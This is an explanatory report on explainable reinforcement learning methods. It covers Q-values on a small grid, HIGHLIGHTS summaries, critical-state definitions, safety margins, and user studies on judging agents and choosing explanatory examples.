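# Global and local explanation methods for reinforcement learning agents

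## Reinforcement learning agents and the kinds of explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn it as much reward as possible. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board and video games, and to control robots. The resulting agents often perform well, but even the people who trained them cannot easily explain their behavior. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain it. Some of its methods describe how an agent behaves overall, and others explain a single decision. Some work on an agent that has already been trained, while others change how the agent learns.

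### A worked example

For example, a robot might be on a grid of six cells: four ordinary cells lettered A to D, a goal and a pit.

| A | B | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| C | Pit | D |

The robot's *state* is the cell it stands in. Its *actions* are up, down, left and right, and a move into the outer wall leaves the robot where it was. After each action the environment returns a number, the *reward*: +10 for entering the goal, −10 for entering the pit and −1 for any other move. Reaching the goal or the pit ends the attempt.

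A *transition* is one step of experience, such as the robot moving up from C to A and receiving a reward of −1. A sequence of transitions is a *trajectory*, and a trajectory that runs from start to end is an *episode*. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. If the policy is to go up in C and D and right in A and B, an episode that starts in C brings rewards of −1, −1 and +10.

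The *return* is the sum of these rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. An agent's *performance* is its expected return, which averages over the possible outcomes when the environment or the policy involves chance. Nothing on this grid is random, so the robot's performance from C is also 6.2.

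The *action value*, or Q-value, is the return to expect from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. In B, moving right is worth 10 and moving down is worth −10. Moving left costs 1 and puts the robot in A, from where the policy collects a return of 8, so it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. The same arithmetic fills in the rest:

| State | Up | Down | Left | Right |
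|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 | 4.58 | 6.2 | 8 |
| B | 8 | −10 | 6.2 | 10 |
| C | 6.2 | 4.58 | 4.58 | −10 |
| D | 10 | 8 | −10 | 8 |

The policy takes the best action in each row, but the choice matters much more in some rows than in others. In B the worst action is 20 points below the best, while in A the gap is only 3.42. Researchers call a state *important* (some say *critical*) when the choice of action there matters by some stated measure, such as this gap.

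An agent has to discover these numbers. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the agent corrects one estimate after every transition:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward, s′ the next state, γ the discount factor and α the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. The maximum is over the actions a′ available to the agent in s′. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and α is one half. The robot starts in B, moves right and receives 10, so its estimate for that move rises from 0 to 5. Next it starts in A and moves right. The target is now −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, so the estimate for this move rises from 0 to 1.75. The effect of the goal's reward spreads backwards in this way, one cell at a time, until the estimates settle at the values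 in the table.

### Why a trained agent is hard to read

Sixteen numbers describe the grid robot completely, and anyone can check them. Checking everything quickly becomes impractical as tasks grow. If a state has ten features that can each take ten values, there are ten billion states, and a person checking one per second would need more than 300 years. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, describes looking at a few critical situations as a compromise, because nobody can inspect an agent's behaviour over the whole state space.

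The agent cannot store such a table either. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) explains that large or continuous state spaces make it impossible to store a policy or its action values exactly, so most methods approximate them with a neural network. The network takes in the features of a state, or the pixels of a screen, and computes an action or a set of Q-values. It has no row for state B. Training produces a large collection of numerical weights, and a typical weight is used in computing the output for a great many states. A reader can run the network to see what the agent would do in any particular state, but cannot tell from the weights what the general rule is, or why it holds.

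Some researchers train a readable policy, such as a small decision tree or a short list of rules, instead of a neural network. This has worked mainly where the state has few features and each is meaningful to a person. Bekkemoen notes that in harder environments the trees can grow too deep and the rule lists too long to follow, and that neither is naturally suited to screen images.

Sequential decisions are harder to explain than ordinary classifications because the value of a decision depends partly on what follows it. In cell A, all four moves bring the same immediate reward, −1, so moving right is better only because of later rewards. An explanation based only on the present state can show which features the agent responded to, but not why the move is good.

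### Two distinctions that cross

A *local* explanation accounts for one decision or a few closely related ones. For example, the robot went right in B because moving right is worth 10 and moving down is worth −10. A *global* explanation describes behaviour across many states, such as that the robot takes the shortest safe route to the goal from every cell. Global claims are harder to support by watching the agent. Someone who saw only episodes that start in C would never learn what the robot does in D, because it never reaches D in those episodes. Bekkemoen divides local explanations into those that use only the immediate context and those that describe the consequences of an action.

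Methods also differ in what they do to the agent. A *post hoc* method explains a finished agent without changing it. An *intrinsic* method, in Bekkemoen's sense, changes the agent, the task or the training process so that learning produces an explanation. This matters in practice to, say, a company that is satisfied with its agent and needs to show that the agent is safe, because an intrinsic method would require retraining or fine-tuning it.

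Post hoc methods can involve training. In agent distillation, researchers train a second, simpler agent to imitate the first, and the method still counts as post hoc because the first agent does not change. Post hoc methods can also depend on the agent's internals. Some work only on neural networks, and some need access to the network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes.

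Researchers have developed methods for all four combinations of scope and timing. HIGHLIGHTS shows a person selected moments of an agent's behaviour. Perturbation saliency maps mark the parts of an image that affect a decision. Lazy-MDPs alter the task so that training reveals the states where acting matters. Reward decomposition splits the reward into named parts so a person can compare actions on each part.

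| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| **Post hoc** | HIGHLIGHTS | Perturbation saliency maps |
| **Intrinsic** | Lazy-MDPs | Reward decomposition |

The categories can overlap. Bekkemoen classifies most distilled decision trees as both global and local, which seems right because the whole tree describes the policy and a single path through it explains one decision.

### How the surveys sort the methods

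Both distinctions are still in everyday use. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents that pursue several objectives, presents them as the field's common taxonomy. But surveys apply the labels inconsistently, so the same method can appear under quite different headings.

Bekkemoen sorts by what happens to the agent. Of the 189 studies in the review, 112 are post hoc and 61 intrinsic. Another 18 form a separate class of interpretable agents, whose policies a person can read directly. (The numbers add up to slightly more than 189 because a few studies belong to two classes.)

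Milani and colleagues, who cover 49 papers, instead group methods by the part of the agent each one explains. "Feature importance" methods explain the immediate context of single actions. "Learning process and MDP" methods explain influential experiences from training or the components of the task. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the formal name for a set-up like the grid, with its states, actions, rewards and rules of movement. "Policy-level" methods explain long-term behaviour.

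Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers in a survey published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026. He sorts explanation methods first by what they explain and then by how they explain it. A method can explain the policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a particular action. The sequence level suits a question like "why did the agent lose this game?", which concerns more than one move but less than the whole policy. Saulières found only 13 works at this level.

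Five methods show how inconsistently the headings are used. Two of them, DRL-Monitor and EDGE, were not mentioned earlier in this report. DRL-Monitor records important transitions while an agent learns, and EDGE identifies the time steps that mattered most for an episode's final reward.

| Method | Bekkemoen | Milani and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | Post hoc, important states | Policy level | Policy, summary by sequences |
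| DRL-Monitor | Intrinsic, important states | Learning process and MDP | Policy, summary by critical states |
| Lazy-MDPs | Intrinsic, important states | Not covered | Policy, human-readable MDP |
| EDGE | Post hoc, important states | Learning process and MDP | Sequence, important elements |
| Reward decomposition | Intrinsic, expected outcome | Learning process and MDP | Action, expected outcomes |

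DRL-Monitor and HIGHLIGHTS both show a person a selection of the agent's experience, so Saulières classifies both as policy summaries. Milani and colleagues separate them because DRL-Monitor traces individual transitions that shaped the learned policy, while HIGHLIGHTS describes long-term behaviour. Bekkemoen also separates them, but because DRL-Monitor operates during learning.

Researchers disagree about the scope of explanations from decision trees that an agent learns directly. Milani and colleagues place these trees under feature importance, their category for single actions, because a person can query the tree about any one choice. Saulières places them at the policy level because the main product is a readable policy, and the explanation of an action follows from it. Both classifications are defensible, and the disagreement is over which use of the tree is primary.

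"Intrinsic" is the term most likely to mislead. Milani and colleagues and *TREX* use it for models that people can understand directly, such as small decision trees, and Saulières likewise ties it to policies that are interpretable by design. Bekkemoen classes most such models as interpretable agents and uses "intrinsic" for systems modified before training, which may still contain an opaque network. According to Bekkemoen, earlier surveys classed much of this second group as post hoc. Two authors can therefore agree on how a method works while one calls it intrinsic and the other calls it post hoc. Bekkemoen's distinction is more useful for judging whether explaining an agent disturbs it, because it depends on whether anyone has changed the agent.

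### Selecting states after training

Most methods that select important states and transitions are post hoc. Bekkemoen, whose count ends in mid-2022, lists 17 post hoc studies of this kind and 4 intrinsic ones, and classes all of them as global in scope except EDGE. Saulières covers research up to 2024 and lists 29 works that summarise policies, but that figure cannot be used to update the ratio because it combines post hoc and intrinsic methods and includes some that rank features instead of selecting states.

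Bekkemoen suggests that researchers do less work on intrinsic methods than on post hoc ones because it is harder. A built-in explanation mechanism is unwelcome if it makes the agent perform worse, a problem that post hoc methods avoid.

According to Bekkemoen, a post hoc method finds its states and transitions in a process separate from the agent's learning, so it does not affect the agent's performance. Intrinsic methods do affect performance, mostly for the better on Bekkemoen's reading of the literature. Post hoc selection requires access to either a *simulator*, a program in which the agent can run and produce new trajectories, or a *buffer*, a stored set of past transitions from which to choose.

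## Explaining a policy by showing its most important moments

In many tasks, most decisions have little effect on the outcome. A car on an empty highway can speed up, slow down or steer slightly without changing the journey much, but a car must slow down at once if the one in front brakes hard. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) explain an agent by showing people what it does in the few states where the choice matters most.

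Amir and Amir (2018) arrived at a similar method the same year in *HIGHLIGHTS*, starting from the problem that recordings of an agent can contain long uninformative stretches. If a self-driving car spends an hour stuck in traffic, a viewer may give up before anything informative happens. They compare their summaries to the highlight videos that sports scouts prepare, but theirs are meant to include failures as well as successes.

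In *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, Huang (2019) points out that a large neural network can represent almost any behaviour, so seeing what it does in one state strictly establishes nothing about what it does in others. But Huang argues that if viewers know that the selected states, and others like them, are the only ones where the agent strongly prefers some actions, they can infer that it acts more or less at random everywhere else. Ten clips would then loosely describe the agent's behaviour across the whole state space.

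Huang illustrates this with a robot that can move only up or right on a grid with two goals, worth 10 and 1. Only one cell is critical, because moving right there commits the robot to the worse goal. The choice matters much less everywhere else. The inference works only if the agent is close to indifferent in the other states and viewers group similar states the same way the method does. Huang assumes that viewers group them this way.

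### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

HIGHLIGHTS needs a finished agent, a simulator to run it in and the agent's action values. With the settings that Amir and Amir used in their experiments, the procedure is:

1. Run the agent through 50 simulations.
2. At every step, score the current state by the gap between its best and worst actions: I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), where the maximum and minimum are over the actions a.
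3. Keep the five highest-scoring states found so far. A new state enters if there is still room, or if its score beats the lowest on the list, which then drops out.
4. Turn each selected state into a clip of 40 consecutive states: the 29 before it, the state itself and the 10 after it.
5. After each new entry, wait 50 steps before considering another state, so that the clips do not overlap.

The summary includes the steps around each important moment because an isolated action often means little. For example, a viewer would not learn much from one second of a self-driving car's journey.

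On the six-cell grid from the previous section, the scores are 3.42 for A, 20 for B, 16.2 for C and 20 for D. Suppose the robot starts in C, the summary has room for one state and there is no waiting period. C enters first because the summary is empty. A scores too low to replace it. B then replaces C because its score is higher, so the viewer sees the robot move to the goal from the cell between the goal and the pit.

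The waiting period can make the algorithm miss important states. If a state enters the list and a far more important one follows 20 steps later, the algorithm never evaluates the later one, and the clip ends before reaching it. Amir and Amir accept such compromises because choosing states during the run saves time and memory. The algorithm has to store only the last 40 states and the clips it has chosen. They note that it is easy to adapt to stored recordings.

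Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor had already used this score in 2013, in work on agents that advise other agents. The adviser could give advice only a limited number of times, and the gap between the best and worst actions helped identify when it was worth giving.

A summary built this way can be repetitive. If the most important moments in Pac-Man are all narrow escapes from ghosts, all five clips may show narrow escapes. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the diversity variant, changes step 3 to compare the new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that state only if the new one scores higher. For example, suppose a full summary contains a ghost escape scoring 100 and a power pellet scene scoring 30, the lowest score in the summary. The agent then makes an almost identical ghost escape that scores 90. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the power pellet scene with the new escape, but HIGHLIGHTS-DIV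 compares the new escape with the old one and leaves the summary unchanged because 90 is lower than 100.

The variant needs a measure of distance between states. If a list of numerical features describes each state, Euclidean distance is enough. Both versions are still used. For example, *From Actions to Words* (2025), which generates written summaries of policies, uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in its user study.

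### Critical states by value and by entropy

Huang and colleagues offer two definitions of a critical state. The first uses action values. A state is critical if

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t,

where the average is over all available actions and t is a threshold that the user sets. The left-hand side is the expected cost of choosing one action at random instead of the best one.

Their alternative looks only at the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. A state is critical if

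H(π(·|s)) < t, where H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across actions. An agent that picks among four actions with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits. If it picks one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Low entropy therefore indicates states where the policy strongly favors one action.

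This works only if the agent spreads its action probabilities more evenly in non-critical states, and ordinary training does not guarantee that. An agent trained only to maximise its return may settle on one action in every state, even where any action would do, and then every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues avoid this by using maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds α times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities to its reward at each step. A larger α encourages more randomness. The agent therefore learns to act more randomly where the choice of action has little effect on its return, and to favour particular actions where a mistake would reduce it greatly.

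Even so, they found the action-value definition more reliable in practice. An agent can collect the randomness bonus by exploiting quirks of the environment. For example, if the environment caps steering commands, the agent can vary its commands above the cap without changing what the car does. Its entropy is then high even though its behaviour is not random.

What an agent's entropy means depends heavily on how the agent learned. *CARL* (2025), a method for training language-model agents on the steps that matter most, relies on the opposite pattern, in which critical states have clearly *higher* entropy because they are difficult decisions where several options look plausible. These findings are probably compatible, because Huang and colleagues' agents had an incentive to be random wherever it was harmless. Without that incentive, high entropy may just mean that the agent has not worked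 out which option is best.

### How the measure changes the selection

Which of two states a viewer sees can depend on whether the importance score subtracts the worst, the average or the second-best action value from the best. If state X has actions worth 10, 9 and −30, and state Y has actions worth 10, 2 and 2, subtracting the worst or the average value ranks X higher, but subtracting the second-best ranks Y higher. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) instead scores a state by the variance of the expected return across its actions, giving each action equal weight.

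| Measure | X (10, 9, −30) | Y (10, 2, 2) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 40 | 8 | X |
| Best minus average | 13.7 | 5.3 | X |
| Variance across actions | 347 | 14.2 | X |
| Best minus second-best | 1 | 8 | Y |

Ranking X first shows the viewer a clip of the agent in a situation where one action would be disastrous, and the viewer learns that the agent avoids that action. The clip is much less useful for learning which of the two good actions the agent prefers, because they differ by only 1 point.

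Ranking Y first shows the viewer the agent's precision. Any action but the good one loses 8 points, and the clip shows that the agent has found the good one. The stakes are lower than in X, though, and a viewer who saw only states like Y might never learn how the agent behaves near a disaster. X therefore seems the better choice for deciding whether an agent is safe, but Y is more informative about exactly what the agent has learned to do.

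Under the entropy definition, which state is more critical depends on how randomly the agent acts. Suppose the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where a higher τ makes it more random. With τ = 1, it splits its choices in X between the two good actions, 73% to 27%, for an entropy of 0.84 bits. In Y it takes the best action almost every time, for an entropy below 0.01 bits, so Y is more critical. With τ = 10, the entropies are 1.07 bits for X and 1.47 bits for Y, so X is more critical. Huang and colleagues' two definitions can therefore disagree about the same agent.

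Using the worst action also has practical problems. Amir and Amir warn that their score may make little sense when many actions are available, because the agent would never consider the worst one. The worst action's value may also be inaccurate, since an agent learns little about actions it rarely tries. Researchers who later adapted HIGHLIGHTS to the Atari version of Pac-Man, which has nine joystick actions, switched to best minus second-best for this reason. But that measure can miss important states. On the Atari joystick, "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect, so if both are the best move, the gap between them is zero, however bad the other seven are.

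The rewards also affect which states a measure selects. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied best minus worst to a Pac-Man agent and found that the important states had Pac-Man right next to food, since eating it and moving away have very different values. The paper accepts that such states can give users an idea of what a policy is doing, but argues that they are not necessarily states an agent should aim for. Other researchers choose moments by quite different criteria, as in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Some object that extreme moments of any kind can mislead viewers about ordinary behaviour.

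All of these scores rely on the agent's own numbers. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure importance by experiment. They run the agent from a state, rerun it many times from the same state with random actions for the first n steps, and take the average drop in return. This drop equals Huang and colleagues' score, the best action value minus the average, if n is 1, the action values are accurate, and the agent otherwise always takes its best action. With a larger n, the drop also includes the harm from several mistakes in a row, which the action values of a single state cannot show.

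The reruns are usually too slow to do while an agent is operating, so Grushin and colleagues compute a quick best-minus-worst score and use their experiments to learn how it relates to the measured drop. From this they derive a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can take before its expected loss is likely to exceed a chosen limit. In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of one agent's losses fell within the 5% of moments with the smallest margins. This is good evidence that failures concentrate in a small, identifiable share of decisions, but a person who watched only those moments would miss about half of the losses.

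### Telling a good agent from a worse one

Amir and Amir tested whether their summaries help people judge an agent's ability. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk learned the rules, passed a quiz and watched summaries of two agents side by side. They then chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf. The videos hid the score, and participants earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice.

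In the first experiment, 40 people each made nine choices, comparing every pair of agents with each of three kinds of summary. Besides HIGHLIGHTS, they saw "First" summaries, which showed the first five clips of the agent's play, and "Random" summaries, which showed five clips from random moments. The odds of choosing the better agent were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with First, and 2.38 times as high as with Random. If people were right half of the time with Random, for example, odds 2.38 times as high would mean they were right about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

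Comparing HIGHLIGHTS with Random is more informative than comparing it with First, because First did unusually badly. First was particularly misleading for the easiest pair, the 200-episode and 2,000-episode agents. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early in the game, which made it look reckless. HIGHLIGHTS had a significant advantage over Random only for the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents. The two weakest agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, and the easiest pair was easy to tell apart even from random clips.

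A second experiment, with 48 new participants, replaced First with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This time both HIGHLIGHTS and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat Random across all the pairs, with odds ratios of 3.06 and 5.15. The diversity variant beat plain HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, with an odds ratio of 4.2. This may be because its summary of the weakest agent included a clip of a ghost catching Pac-Man, which participants often mentioned in their explanations.

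People's confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. For the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents in the first experiment, they chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with Random but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think it is enough because they do not know what it left out.

Participants also rated which summary was more helpful, on a scale where 7 meant a strong preference for HIGHLIGHTS and 4 meant no preference. The median was 6 against First and 5 against Random, but the preference was statistically significant only for the best agent. This may be because a weak agent has few skills to show, or because its action values are less accurate, so the algorithm picks worse moments.

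These experiments support only the claim that, in one game, five well-chosen clips help people rank agents better than five random clips do. Ranking agents does not require a viewer to predict what they will do. Even for ranking, summarizing each agent separately may not be ideal, since *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability can behave alike in their most important states.

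### Knowing when to take control

Huang and colleagues instead aim to help a person supervising an agent decide when to take over from it. They reason that a person who has seen the agent's critical states will face three situations. If the person does not consider the current state critical, there is no reason to intervene. If the state is critical and resembles one where the person has already seen the agent act correctly, the person can give the agent the benefit of the doubt. If the person considers the state critical but was shown nothing like it, the agent probably has no strong preference for the right action, and the person should take over.

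Their first study checked whether people respond to mistakes in this way, using the video game Pong. They assigned 72 Mechanical Turk participants to six groups. Five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers had constructed by hand:

- The *correct* set contained no errors.
- The *false-negative* set left out a state that really is critical.
- Two *false-positive* sets, one milder than the other, included a state that is not critical.
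- The *incorrect-action* set showed the paddle making the wrong move in a critical state.

The sixth group saw no states and learned only that the policy wins 95% of the time. Everyone then looked at six game positions and decided whether to take control in each. Participants had agreed beforehand that only two were critical.

Wrong actions had a strong effect compared with the correct set. They lowered people's trust and their willingness to deploy the agent, and made them more likely to think it needed help. False positives and false negatives had no significant effect on these ratings. People who saw such errors tended to take control more often in the two critical positions, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.11).

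People also took control unnecessarily. Almost half of those who saw the correct set still intervened in a critical position, although they had just watched the agent handle a similar one well. The group that knew only the win rate intervened somewhat more often. The study averaged 12 people per group, so it could easily have missed modest effects.

The main study used real neural networks instead of constructed examples. Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway. Policy A trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 time steps. Policy B trained for 3,000 and crashed about once every 640. Their overall crash rates were similar, but B failed in a few simple traffic situations that A could handle.

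The researchers ran each policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the most critical 10% of states. They clustered these into ten groups of similar states and took the most critical state from each. Like HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, this avoids showing many similar states. One group of participants saw the ten critical states of each policy, another saw random samples of ten states, and a third watched one minute of continuous driving.

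Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations, seven of them critical. Those who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from policy B than from policy A (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups made this distinction. Because the result pools the seven critical situations, it shows that people were warier of B in general, but not that they knew which situations B could not handle.

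Among the study's 60 participants, the critical-states group was also less inclined than the others to take over from either policy. Huang and colleagues regard this as a sign of better-founded trust. It could equally be a drawback, because both policies crash fairly often and the study did not measure whether taking over would have prevented any crashes. Some crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake. When asked directly about trust, people who saw critical states tended to favour A, but the difference was not statistically significant.

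### Why its proponents prefer this approach

The main practical advantage, shared with other post hoc methods, is that the agent needs no retraining. Amir and Amir produced their summaries after training had finished, so the clips show the final policy a user would get. Huang and colleagues add that their definitions need only the outputs of the policy or the action-value function. Given those outputs and a simulator or some recordings, a buyer could in principle examine a supplier's agent without seeing its weights.

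Both advantages have conditions. The entropy definition suits agents trained with a bonus for randomness, so using it on an agent trained without one might require retraining. The action-value definition avoids this problem, but not every agent learns action values. Scoring a state requires only the agent's outputs, but clustering the states in the driving study also required the activity of the network's last hidden layer, which an outsider would not normally have.

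Amir and Amir treat errors in an agent's own estimates mainly as a defect of the method, because a poor agent may fail to recognise the states that people consider important. They suggest combining the scores of several agents. Huang and colleagues instead consider such errors part of what the viewer needs to see. If a car's critical states do not include red lights where it must stop, the car has failed to learn something basic, and the user can decline to ride in it.

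That argument is appealing, but it depends on viewers knowing the task well and noticing that something is missing, which is a lot to expect. In the Pong study, leaving out a critical state barely changed how much people trusted the agent. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest showing additional states, critical or not, to correct viewers' impressions. They also leave open what to do about an agent that performs very well but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect people should not trust it, because it will probably fail in situations unlike those it trained on.

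## Choosing examples that help a viewer predict the agent

The HIGHLIGHTS and critical-states methods rank moments by how much is at stake. Other researchers choose examples by what a viewer will infer from them, then test whether the viewer can predict what the agent will do in new situations. The two criteria can favour very different examples.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a delivery robot that loses 1 point for every action and 3 points for driving through mud. A viewer knows that actions carry a penalty, but not how large the penalty for mud is. In the first demonstration, the robot takes two extra actions to go around mud, so the viewer can infer that the mud penalty is at least as large as the penalty for two actions. The viewer might now expect the robot to take almost any detour to avoid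 mud. In the second, a detour would take four extra actions and the robot drives straight through, so the mud penalty must be between the penalties for two and four actions.

In both demonstrations the robot's route is only 1 point better than the alternative, so a method that looks for large gaps in value would tend to skip them. They are informative because the two routes are so close in value. A robot would steer around a pit whether the penalty for falling in was 10 points or 10,000, so a viewer who sees it do this learns little about how it weighs one penalty against another.

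When people teach a task, they seem to choose demonstrations that make the goal clear. *Showing versus Doing* (2016) models a teacher who prefers paths that make the goal easiest for an observer to work out. In its experiments, people teaching a task chose paths that broadly fitted this model.

### Two models of the viewer

To choose examples this way, an algorithm needs a model of how the viewer generalises. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the problem as

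choose T to maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π\*), where T contains k examples.

Here π\* is the agent's policy, M is the model of the viewer, and π̂(T, M) is the policy that viewer would reconstruct from the examples T. The function ρ measures how similar the two policies are. Which examples are best depends on M.

One kind of viewer works out what the agent is trying to achieve and then predicts what would achieve it. Computer scientists call the first step *inverse reinforcement learning*, because it runs from behaviour back to rewards. The usual version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the viewer already knows about, such as mud and actions, and that only the weights w are unknown. If the agent always acts optimally, each demonstration rules out some weights:

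w · (μ_shown − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

Each μ lists how much of each feature a route accumulates, with later amounts discounted if the task discounts them. The robot's first detour crosses one fewer patch of mud than the direct route but takes two more actions, so the inequality becomes −w_mud + 2w_action ≥ 0. Since both weights are negative, a patch of mud must be penalized at least twice as heavily as an action. For this viewer, Lage and colleagues use an existing algorithm, SCOT, which looks for the smallest set of trajectories that rules out as many weights as the agent's whole policy would.

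The other kind of viewer uses *imitation learning*, which means they do not reason about goals and expect the agent to do what it did in similar states. Lage and colleagues represent the states as a network with stronger links between more similar states, and let the known actions spread along the links to states the viewer has not seen. Their algorithm adds one example at a time, picking the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions for the remaining states.

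The imitation model makes weaker assumptions about the agent, because a viewer can copy a bad policy as easily as a good one. Inferring rewards from behaviour works properly only if the behaviour is optimal for some reward. Huang notes that reinforcement learning does not guarantee such a policy, so the reward-based method in Huang's dissertation does not apply directly to policies learned this way. This seriously limits the method's use for explaining trained agents, because an agent's mistakes are often what a user most needs to know about.

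### Allowing for imprecise viewers

Exact inference asks a lot of a person. The viewer would have to notice that a manoeuvre is very slightly worse than the best one under some candidate set of weights, and then reject those weights completely. A year before the work on critical states, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, tried to model less precise viewers of a simulated self-driving car. Their viewer considers many candidate weights θ and updates them with each demonstration:

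P(θ | demonstrations) ∝ P(θ) × P(demonstration 1 | θ) × P(demonstration 2 | θ) × …

The algorithm selects up to ten traffic situations, each time adding the one that most raises the probability of the car's true weights. Under exact inference, P(demonstration | θ) is 1 if the drive is optimal for candidate weights θ and 0 if it is not. The approximate models instead measure the distance d between the drive the viewer saw and the best drive for θ. Some keep θ if d is below a threshold and discard it otherwise. Others multiply its probability by exp(−λd), which makes θ less likely without ruling it out. The distance can be the difference in reward, the average physical distance between the two paths, or whether both drives follow the same broad strategy, such as merging in front of another car.

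The candidate examples were 21,216 generated situations on a three-lane road with one other car. Most were uninformative because the two cars never got in each other's way. The exact model needed only one example, a situation in which every wrong set of weights would have produced slightly different driving. The approximate models needed more examples.

After exclusions, 161 people each saw the examples from one model. They then tried to recognise the car's driving among four options in six new situations, and their score combined correctness with confidence. People who saw examples from the best model, which used physical distance and a threshold, did better than those who saw the single example from exact inference (p = 0.025). This result probably overstates the approach's benefit a little, because the researchers picked the best of five models and tested it on the same data. Most of the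 other approximate models were not much better than exact inference.

Huang and colleagues also made a harder comparison, between the best model and eight randomly chosen situations, which imitate what a passenger might happen to see. The model's advantage was not significant (p = 0.23). Looking for the reason, they found that people generalised badly from one strategy to its opposite. For example, someone who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think that it always merged in front. These people did worse on the unseen strategy than people who had seen neither.

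The researchers therefore added examples until every strategy appeared at least once. With this change, their best model beat the random examples (p = 0.049), but random examples with the same coverage did not (p = 0.159). This evidence is weak because the first p-value barely passes the usual threshold, the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they recruited the groups at different times. The test situations were also of the same types that the coverage rule guaranteed people would see, so part of the gain may come from recognizing those types rather than from understanding the car's priorities better.

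The need for coverage suggests that people do not rely on inferred rewards alone. Huang later tested this by comparing several models with participants' ratings of how likely each drive was. Models of reward inference correlated with the ratings at 0.34 to 0.40, and a model based on recalling similar examples correlated at 0.40. Versions of a hybrid model, in which a drive is likely only if both kinds of reasoning support it, correlated at 0.40 to 0.61.

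Huang also simulated viewers who overlook a feature in the car's reward function, such as sudden braking. They learned much less from the examples, because many of the car's choices did not look optimal under any weighting of the features they considered. Viewers who considered an extra, irrelevant feature learned about as well as before.

### When the summary fits the wrong viewer

Lage and colleagues tested what happens when the algorithm has the wrong model of its viewer. They used a grid where tile colour determines reward, a small version of Pac-Man, and an HIV treatment simulator in which the agent reads six biomarkers and decides which of two drugs to give. For each task, they built summaries for both kinds of viewer, then had simulated viewers of both kinds reconstruct the policy.

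Simulated viewers generally predicted the agent's actions best from a summary designed for their type of viewer. In Pac-Man, though, the viewer that infers the agent's reward did about as well with a summary designed for a viewer that imitates the agent. The table gives the share of the agent's actions that each simulated viewer predicted correctly in states outside the summary. It covers the grid and HIV summaries that Lage and colleagues later showed to people.

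| Task | Summary built for | Imitating viewer | Reward-inferring viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Imitation | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| HIV | Reward inference | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Grid | Imitation | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Grid | Reward inference | 0.24 | 0.91 |

Random guessing would score 0.25 on the HIV task and 0.20 on the grid, so a mismatched summary of the grid helped very little. The effect of a mismatched summary differed more between viewers on the HIV task, where an imitating viewer lost 13 percentage points and a reward-inferring viewer lost 47.

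On Mechanical Turk, 147 people each saw one of these summaries for one task and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. On the HIV task, people who saw the imitation summary got 45% right and those who saw the reward summary got 33%, a difference of about one question in nine (p < 0.001). Most of them seemed to be imitating, since 78% described comparing the new patient with the examples and only one person described anything like inferring a goal.

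On the grid, the choice of summary made no difference (38% against 37%). People there reasoned in more varied ways. About 27% described inferring rewards, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Those who described inferring rewards scored 66%, and those who described imitation scored 27%. This gap is hard to interpret because people who can explain a good strategy may have understood the task better. Even people who described inferring rewards did no better with the summary built for that kind of reasoning.

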